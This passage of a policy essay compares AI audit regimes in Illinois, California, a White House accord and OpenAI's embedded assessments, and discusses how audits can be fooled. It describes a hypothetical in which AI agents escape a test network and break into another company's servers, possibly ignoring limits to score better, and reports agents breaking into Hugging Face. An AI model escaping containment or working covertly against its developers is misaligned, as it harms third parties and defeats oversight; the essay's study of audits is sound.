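- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer could have an excellent framework and a clean audit without ever having considered the attack that worries the hospital most, because this definition may not cover it. If a criminal asked the model for a working attack on the hospital's server and then launched it himself, the incident would probably fall outside the definition, because the Act counts expert help with weapons but not with hacking. If the model attacked the server on its own, the incident would be of a kind the definition covers but might be too small to qualify.

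### A strict rule missed and a lax rule met

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each release ten versions of a model in a year. Both want to know whether the model could give a user expert help with a chemical weapon. Alder's framework requires 200 hours of expert testing before each release, while Birch's requires 10. Each company will withhold a version if its testers get such help from it.

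Suppose a developer called Alder follows its testing rule for nine releases, but is in a hurry before the tenth and stops after 150 hours. Another developer, Birch, does its required 10 hours of testing every time. Suppose skilled testers would take 100 hours on average to find a serious flaw, if there were one.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Testing required before release | 200 hours | 10 hours |
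| Testing done | 200 hours nine times, 150 hours once | 10 hours ten times |
| Chance of catching a flaw in the least-tested version | 78% | 10% |
| Flawed versions released, on average, if all ten have a flaw | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Likely audit finding | A deviation from the framework | Compliance |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | None |

Alder's worst release was about eight times as likely to be stopped as any of Birch's, yet Alder has the worse audit report. The Act also makes it a violation in itself for a developer not to follow its own framework, so only Alder risks a fine.

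A customer who looks only at the verdict can be systematically misled. Suppose that careful developers write strict rules and get through a year without a material deviation 80 per cent of the time, while careless developers write lax rules and manage it 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean audit is then 80/95, or 0.84, so a clean audit is slight evidence that the developer is careless. If the state instead wrote one strict rule for everyone, and careful developers still met it 80 per cent of the time but careless ones only 30 per cent, the same work by the auditors would give a ratio of about 2.7.

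The Act also gives Alder two ways to get a clean report next year. It can make sure that it never stops early again, or it can take the cheaper option of changing its rule to 150 hours and publishing a justification. The fine alone may not persuade Alder to do either, because $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $600 million, and even the $3 million maximum for later violations is only 0.5 per cent. A published report that it broke a safety promise could cost Alder more, and would also give it a reason to do one or the other.

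The audit is still useful. Without it, Alder's customers might never have heard about the release that got 150 hours. A developer that writes a strict rule and then ignores it is dangerous, and an annual audit is a sensible way to catch one. But it is a mistake to use the audit to compare companies that wrote different rules.

### What discourages a lax rule

Birch has to publish its framework, so anyone can see that it tests for only 10 hours. Customers and journalists could compare this with Alder's 200 hours, and Birch would find the difference hard to explain. This is a good defence of the Illinois approach as long as the frameworks contain numbers. But Birch could promise "testing by qualified experts in proportion to the risk". Outsiders would then have no figure to compare, and the auditor would struggle to find a deviation. The Act gives developers a reason to be vague, because it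 punishes them for breaking their frameworks but not for writing vague ones. Birch could also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it would normally have to say what kind of information it had removed and why.

The summaries that come with each new model may help more. If Birch had to report that its assessment found no serious flaw, a reader would ask how hard Birch had looked for one. The Act requires summaries of both the assessments and their results, but it does not say that the summaries must include the hours spent, the testers' skills or the number of attempts.

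The ban on false statements does little against a developer that is open about its low standards. Birch breaks no rule by saying that it tests for 10 hours. It could break the Act by calling this "exhaustive testing", since the Act forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Even then, Birch could defend itself by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban therefore works best alongside publication, because it makes describing a lax rule as a strict one risky.

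The Act also calls for recommendations, but only where there are material deviations, and they concern how the developer can better ensure compliance. An auditor could advise Alder to stop managers from cutting tests short, but would have no duty to say that Birch's rule was too weak if Birch had followed it perfectly. The Act doesn't forbid the auditor from adding this, and the detailed assessment of internal controls would be a natural place for it, but Birch is paying for the report and might not welcome the extra opinion.

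Standards could eventually narrow the gap between the two companies. One of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If most of the industry came to regard 200 hours as the minimum, Birch would have to describe its approach to that standard. The Act does not clearly oblige Birch to adopt the standard, but the company would find it awkward to explain publicly why 10 hours was enough.

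Employees are freer than the auditor to raise concerns. The Act protects staff responsible for handling safety incidents when they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no rule. A Birch engineer who thought that 10 hours was reckless could therefore tell the state's attorney general without alleging a violation. The attorney general would learn something that the audit might omit, but could not fine Birch under the Act merely for having a lax rule.

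### How California's audit came to be about controls

California already requires large developers to publish a framework. In September 2026 it passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors. As SB 813 developed, legislators moved from auditing the AI system towards auditing the arrangements around it.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models and applications. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified product injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

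By the summer, the bill no longer contained the presumption, but it still dealt with the system itself. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes two kinds of "covered audit". In one, an auditor would verify whether an AI system or model complied with state law. In the other, the auditor would assess it against an "advanced safety standard", meant for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" in safety and reliability. A new state commission would have written this standard, with criteria that included whether the system had reached and maintained a level of risk appropriate to its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected.

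"Appropriate" sets no numerical limit, but it would have required someone other than the developer to decide how much risk was too much. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a covered AI audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer has put in place for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law.

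Under the July definition, an auditor would have asked whether the imagined chatbot complied with the law, whereas under the final definition the auditor asks whether the company has the controls it needs to comply. The difference may be small in some cases. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is arguably a system put in place for the chatbot, so an auditor could test it by attacking it. But the law does not say that the auditor must, and a signed record showing that the developer tested the filter might be enough.

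California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing ways to measure them. However, the audits the state defines are mainly about companies' controls. Designated organisations may well offer to test AI systems too, since the law does not limit them to covered audits.

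### The audit in court

SB 813 does not require audits, but it gives them some weight in lawsuits over harm caused by AI. Having performed an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", the case.

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong drug dose and the patient sues its developer. Under the early version of the bill, the patient would have had to overcome the presumption in favor of a certified developer. Under the enacted law, the developer can show the court that it was audited, and the patient can reply that the auditor looked at how the company kept records and never checked a dose. The court then decides how much the audit matters.

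The provision refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A developer with a bad report could apparently cite the audit too, although the patient's lawyers would presumably want to present the findings. The enacted version seems better than one that requires a court to presume reasonable care from a certificate, because the certificate's value to the developer would then no longer depend on how closely it bore on the harm. In a case about drug doses, a judge who can weigh the audit can give a test of drug doses much more weight than an examination of record-keeping.

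### A register of auditors

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029 and that only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits from that date. They must give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the bill's rules. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

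A hospital can tell from an auditor's registration that the auditor is subject to certain rules of conduct, but not whether a particular audit was any good. Registration is therefore itself a process attestation. It could still improve audits, because auditors would risk losing their registration if they broke the rules.

BSA, a software trade association, opposed SB 813 while it was before the legislature. It thought a state scheme was premature, that the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent, and that California should build on national and international standards. The final text partly addresses the last objection by requiring the agency to consider existing standards and align its own criteria with them where practicable. The objection about competence will remain open until the agency publishes its criteria, because the requirement that a verifier have "sufficient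 technical expertise" could exclude weak applicants or admit nearly everyone, depending on how the agency applies it.

These laws may matter most as preparation. Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, the definition of a covered audit will determine what kind of audit companies have to buy. It would then be worth restoring the July wording, or at least adding tests of the system to the current wording.

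### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe its main parts. Together they form four layers of checking:

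1. The company sets up internal controls.
2. Its own staff audit them.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether they are working.
4. A committee of the company's board evaluates the reports of both sets of auditors.

The arrangement resembles how large companies oversee their accounts. Each layer can catch what the one below has missed, for instance when internal auditors are reluctant to criticise a senior manager. But the other three layers depend on the first, the controls. If the controls allow a model to go on sale after 10 hours of testing, the internal auditors, the external auditor and the board committee can all confirm that the model was tested for 10 hours without assessing whether that was enough.

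Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the steps Rugaber and colleagues describe, each company instead hires its own auditor and reports to its own board.

Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December to discuss dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement on the result. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum internal standards for their controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

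The companies also agreed to announce, by the end of December, plans for controls that monitor their models' alignment and stop the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, includes a longer quotation that describes the plans due in December as "a roadmap and timeline". The quoted passages give no date by which these controls must work.

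The order of these deadlines is odd, because an auditor needs criteria before starting an audit, but the companies could hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards were due. That month might be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but less so if a company settles for whatever its auditor can easily confirm. The standards are internal, so, as in Illinois, the companies write the rules they are audited against, but here they have no duty to publish them.

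The companies could honour the agreement by hiring an auditor to assess whether controls are working, which the auditor could do largely from the company's records. But the phrase "to monitor model safety" also allows a better kind of audit, which would require the auditor to test the model, or at least watch how it behaves.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
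| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, yearly from 2028 if it is large enough | No | No, but the signatories have promised one |
| What does the auditor examine? | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | Whether internal controls are working |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | The developer | State law, where it sets a level | The developer |
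| Who sees the findings? | The public, with redactions | The law does not require publication | A committee of the company's board |
| What if there is no audit? | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing | No legal penalty |

The Accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. That would affect Illinois, which lets a developer comply with its Act by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal rules would have to require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Because the Accord is voluntary, it seems unlikely to qualify in its present form.

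### Asking whether the risk is acceptable

Anthropic has proposed a different role for outside evaluators. Its June 2026 proposal for federal rules would require developers of advanced AI to engage independent evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report, which sets out how dangerous the developer thinks its models are. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the developer about the overall level of risk.

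An auditor in Illinois can report that Birch did the 10 hours of testing it promised. Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator could report that 10 hours of testing cannot support a claim that the risk is low. Alder's evaluator might decide that shortening its test had made little difference, because 150 hours would still catch most serious flaws. Alder would then correctly rank above Birch.

The evaluator's opinion would depend on judgement, so two competent evaluators might disagree. Compliance is easier to check, since another auditor with the same records should find the same missing 50 hours. A developer might also look for an evaluator who shared its optimism, but the published review would have to give reasons, which other experts could criticise.

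Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay that the committee also quotes. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He says the government should block or reverse a model's release if the model does not meet "high standards of safety". He compares this to the way America regulates aircraft.

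Such a scheme would replace the developer's own rule with a public one, but somebody would have to write it. In 2024, Anthropic said that it was not obvious which standards AI systems should have to meet, and that the way to learn was to try a testing regime. This uncertainty is a fair excuse for the legislators who let developers write their own rules. It is also a reason to begin with published opinions on risk, since an evaluator can explain why a test is too weak before anyone has agreed on how strong it should be.

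### When agents escape from a test

MLex links the demand for outside audits to the fact that AI companies' own agents can surprise them. A hypothetical incident of this kind shows what a compliance audit can find and what it would leave to others.

Suppose Alder wants to know how well a new model can hack. It runs many copies of the model as agents on a practice network that should be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents find a way out and break into another company's servers. Nobody at Alder notices until the next morning.

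Alder's framework requires an engineer to sign a form before each test confirming that the network is closed. The auditor finds that nobody signed the form for this test. The framework also requires staff to respond to alarms within an hour, but the logs show that the first alarm went unanswered for nine hours. A compliance audit is well suited to finding both failures because each can be found by comparing a written rule with a record.

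The auditor might not have found the missing signature before the incident. If Alder ran 200 tests in a year, skipped the form in 20 of them and let the auditor pick 25 at random, the auditor would find at least one missing form about 94 per cent of the time. If Alder had skipped the form only once, which was enough in this case, the chance would be 12.5 per cent. Because the audit is annual, even repeated lapses could continue for months before anyone outside the company saw them.

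Suppose instead that the engineer went through every item on the form and signed it, and the agents escaped through a weakness the form did not mention. Staff answered the alarm in 50 minutes, but the agents had already broken in by then. Alder followed its framework in every respect, and a compliance auditor would have to say so. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling.

In either case, the signed forms don't show why the agents left. The agents might have misunderstood the boundaries of the test, or understood them and ignored them to get a better score. They might have worked separately or helped one another. To find out, investigators would have to read the agents' messages and any record of their reasoning, then rerun the test under different conditions. Suppose some agents escape in 12 of 100 repeat runs, but in only 3 of 100 when the instructions expressly forbid them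 to leave the network. Alder would learn that clearer instructions reduce escapes but don't reliably prevent them, which it could not have learned by checking signatures. It would also have a test to use on the next model.

The behavioural study also has gaps, because investigators who read only the agents' messages would not learn that engineers had been skipping the form for months, or that a manager had told them to. Alder needs to know this too, since a better-behaved model would still run on a network that nobody had checked.

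Alder might not have to report the escape to Illinois at once. The state's Act defines a critical safety incident as harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, unauthorised access to a model's weights with the same result, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the break-in hurt nobody and did limited damage, only the last could apply, and Alder would have to study the agents' behaviour to know whether they had deceived anyone. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer that never looked closely at its agents' behaviour might never have to report the incident.

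## Who pays the auditor, what the auditor sees and how attestations are faked

An auditor who found Alder's unsigned forms would have to describe them in a report Alder was paying for. Economists have measured how much this kind of conflict of interest matters, though in factories rather than AI companies.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

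The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

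The researchers took 473 factories and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
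4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors were 80 per cent less likely to do this under the new system, which cut the figure to about 6 per cent. To illustrate the effect with an invented figure, suppose that 40 of every 100 readings were truly within the limit and that auditors always reported those correctly. Then 69 readings would pass under the old system, 58 per cent of them correctly, and 46 would pass under the new one, 87 per cent of them correctly.

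The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

The new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under one system with its work under the other.

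The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody rechecked the readings, a factory could still bribe the auditor on top of the flat fee. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

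### What AI audit rules copy and omit

The Illinois Act forbids fees that depend on an audit's result and mutual financial interests between the auditor and the developer. Alder therefore cannot offer its auditor a bonus for a clean report, just as a factory in the new Gujarat system could not. But Alder still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who criticises it this year may lose the contract next year. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues think a ban on contingent fees is not enough. They wanted the industry to make progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

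Auditors on California's register can also be removed from it. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power when 29 per cent of audits contained false passes. The threat of removal is weak unless someone is likely to discover a false report.

The White House Accord omits even more. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may conduct them.

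Rechecks would need some adjustment for AI. If an auditor in Gujarat invented ten readings, there was about an 89 per cent chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. An AI auditor might have only one client and put one false conclusion in its annual report. If the regulator rechecked one conclusion in five, it would have only a 20 per cent chance of rechecking the false one. The regulator would do better to recheck the most important conclusions in every audit. This should be affordable, since there are far fewer frontier developers than factories.

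It would also have to recheck tests and records in different ways. A second team can attack the chatbot again, much as the engineering colleges took a second sample of wastewater. But it cannot repeat last spring's 3,000 hours of testing, so it can only read the same logs as the first team and may be fooled in the same way if they are false.

### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating agencies

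Some proposals would rely much more heavily on private auditors. Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, proposes a system of licensed private verifiers, and Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar one. The government would set standards for outcomes and license verifiers to check whether developers meet them. A developer that chose to take part would need a verifier's certificate and would gain partial protection from some kinds of liability. A verifier that failed to ensure the standards were met could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise the developers they oversee.

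The attraction is that verifiers would compete to find better ways of measuring safety, and the government would not have to develop all the expertise itself. Freedman also hopes to keep technical facts separate from political choices. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, rejects both arguments. He points out that the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics, and he thinks verifiers would compete on speed and price instead of rigour.

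His main example is the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. Agencies that refused would lose business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened any agency's survival. The agencies also had government approval, as the AI verifiers would.

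Other research on ratings supports his point about incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency the companies paid seemed to have more business at stake.

Whether the threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from leniency depends on how soon the leniency would be discovered. Suppose a lenient verifier earns an extra £2 million a year and its licence is worth £10 million. If only a disaster would expose it, and the disaster takes ten years to arrive, the verifier gains £20 million before losing the licence. If rechecks expose it within a year, it gains at most £2 million. AI disasters may be rare even among badly run companies, so a regulator that waits for one could leave a lenient verifier in business for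 a long time.

The regulator must also be willing to take the licence away. Scholl notes that Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, lost their customers after the scandal, but that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. If three verifiers served the whole AI industry, a regulator would also find it hard to close one.

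Customers may not demand strict verifiers either. Scholl observes that someone buying a building wants it to meet a strict fire code because they would suffer in a fire. But some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because they would bear only part of the harm. A hospital, for example, has good reason to care whether its chatbot gives patients the wrong dose, but less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger attack a power station.

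Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the science of testing. The Gujarat experiment partly addresses this objection, because its auditors could not compete for customers but could still earn more by being accurate. More auditors wanted to take part than the researchers had work for.

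To pay AI verifiers for accuracy, a regulator would need a correct answer to check theirs against. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model, send the copy to several verifiers and pay a bonus to those that found the flaw. Scholl's argument is convincing against a system in which developers choose their verifiers and nobody checks the verifiers' work. It is weaker against a system that assigns verifiers at random and tests them with planted flaws, although, judging by the evidence he discusses, no one has tried that with AI.

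### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can report only on what the developer lets it see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards were terrible. Brundage's institute, AVERI, has an interest in the growth of auditing and endorsed the bill that became the Illinois Act, as MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records.

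| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests expose; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
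| 2. Moderate | Months; also samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
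| 4. Very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

These levels make a large difference to a process attestation. At level 1, an auditor would largely take the developer's word that testers spent 3,000 hours on the chatbot. At level 2, she could read a sample of the logs, interview the testers and repeat some of their tests. At level 3, she could follow major decisions about testing and release as the company made them. At level 4, she would also look for signs of tampering in the records. The hospital might see the same sentence about 3,000 hours on all four certificates, so the certificate should also state the level.

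Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Alder, with revenue of $600 million, could buy a level 2 audit for about as much as the largest fine it could face for a first violation in Illinois. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its contributors considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

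The levels also link how auditors are paid to how much access they get. At level 2, auditors must disclose the terms of their engagement and avoid depending too heavily on one client. At level 3, someone other than the company they audit must pay them.

Auditors also need to keep some things from the developer. If Alder could read the auditor's test questions, it could train its next model to answer them. MINT quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that, under an arrangement for outside testing, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

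### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo concluded that evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

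Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators that September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research would examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
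- METR would assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce would look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire would study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience would be OpenAI's researchers, though it would also publish findings.

Two of these projects roughly fit the scale of assurance levels. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff would spend six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They could read the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts of past training and tests, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. The length fits level 1, but some of the material belongs to level 2. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team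 of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is closer to level 2. Level 3 assessors have the authority to examine anything, which neither project grants. The assessors in these projects may well catch carelessness in the areas they study, but they are unlikely to find something that OpenAI has set out to hide.

Critics focused on the gap between this access and Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been its technical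 contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the admission comes from OpenAI itself. Transluce likewise says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

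OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Ahmad, one of its managers, added that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but in making it OpenAI concedes that it has not yet kept its promise. Zvi likewise says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House Accord.

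The rules on publication may matter as much as access. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Under the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if it confirms the claim independently, for instance from the system's logs, or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may never learn that the system was off. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

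Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo argues for embedded evaluators partly because of the risks from such models. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce has at least promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused every request to examine one monitoring system, readers could find that out, which they could not do from an ordinary certificate.

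Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, apart from computing, equipment and office space. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides whether they get more access, and will negotiate the terms of a larger assessment that Transluce hopes to begin in early 2027. An embedded assessor that charges nothing might still be tempted to soften a finding to secure another invitation, just as a lenient auditor in Gujarat could expect another fee.

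### How process evidence fails

A developer can mislead an auditor without forging anything, most easily by choosing a narrow scope, such as an audit that covers the customer chatbot but not the hacking agents. Desai would question the objectivity of an auditor that had helped design the controls under review. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor excluded and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of leaving the subject out.

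Documents also go out of date when the product changes. At level 2, auditors could check whether the model on sale is still the one they audited by comparing statistical patterns in the answers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a certificate should name the version and settings it covers and lapse automatically after a material change. This would help the hospital, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

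Other records exist mainly because an audit is coming. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day. An AI developer that expects its auditor in March could hold a year's overdue safety reviews in February. The minutes would be genuine, and the auditor might find a record of every required review, even though the company had released models for eleven months without reviewing them. The auditor would catch this by comparing the date of each review with the date of the release it was meant to precede.

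Some records are invented outright. The false readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit, where they showed compliance without looking too good. An auditor could look for a similar pattern in AI records. If Alder's framework requires 200 hours of testing and every log shows between 200 and 203, somebody may have made up the logs to meet the requirement. Honest testers who stop as soon as they reach the minimum would produce the same pattern, so the auditor would need to check another source, such as the testers' invoices or computer usage records.

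Language models make paperwork easier to fabricate, so convincing documents are weaker evidence that a developer was careful. Suppose that 90 per cent of careful developers used to produce a good set of risk assessments and test reports, but only 30 per cent of careless ones went to the trouble. The documents would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that careful developers were three times as likely to have them. If a chatbot can draft them in an afternoon and 80 per cent of careless developers now have them, the ratio falls to about 1.1, assuming the share of careful developers who have them stays at 90 per cent.

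Test transcripts pose a particular problem because a language model writes half of a genuine one, and a developer could use the same model to write a fake. The auditor's best defence is to repeat some of the tests. Suppose Alder's records show attacks succeeding 2 per cent of the time, but when the auditor repeats 100 attacks under the same conditions, nine succeed. If the true rate were 2 per cent, nine or more would succeed in fewer than one in a thousand such checks. Alder would have to explain the difference, although it would not prove fraud, since the model or its filters might have changed.

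Auditors can use AI to analyse large numbers of documents, but its analysis can be unreliable. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer that wanted to hide a bad test result could bury it in 50,000 pages of routine records and hope the auditor and her software missed it. An auditor with only six days might learn more by rerunning a few important tests.

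## Whether process certificates have predicted outcomes in other industries

An audit that misses a lot may still identify the safer companies more often than not. AI certificates are too new to have much of a record, but factories, hospitals and websites have held process certificates for decades, and researchers have compared outcomes for certified and uncertified organizations.

The closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. To earn the certificate, a company needs a working management system but not a low accident rate. A speaker on *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from LRQA, which sells such certificates, concedes this and mentions that critics object to it.

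### Injuries at certified workplaces

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries for two reasons. Safer workplaces may be more eager to seek certification, or the work of earning and keeping it may make them safer. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, found both. They combined records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers with US government injury data for individual workplaces. The workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, total cases fell by a further 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 per cent.

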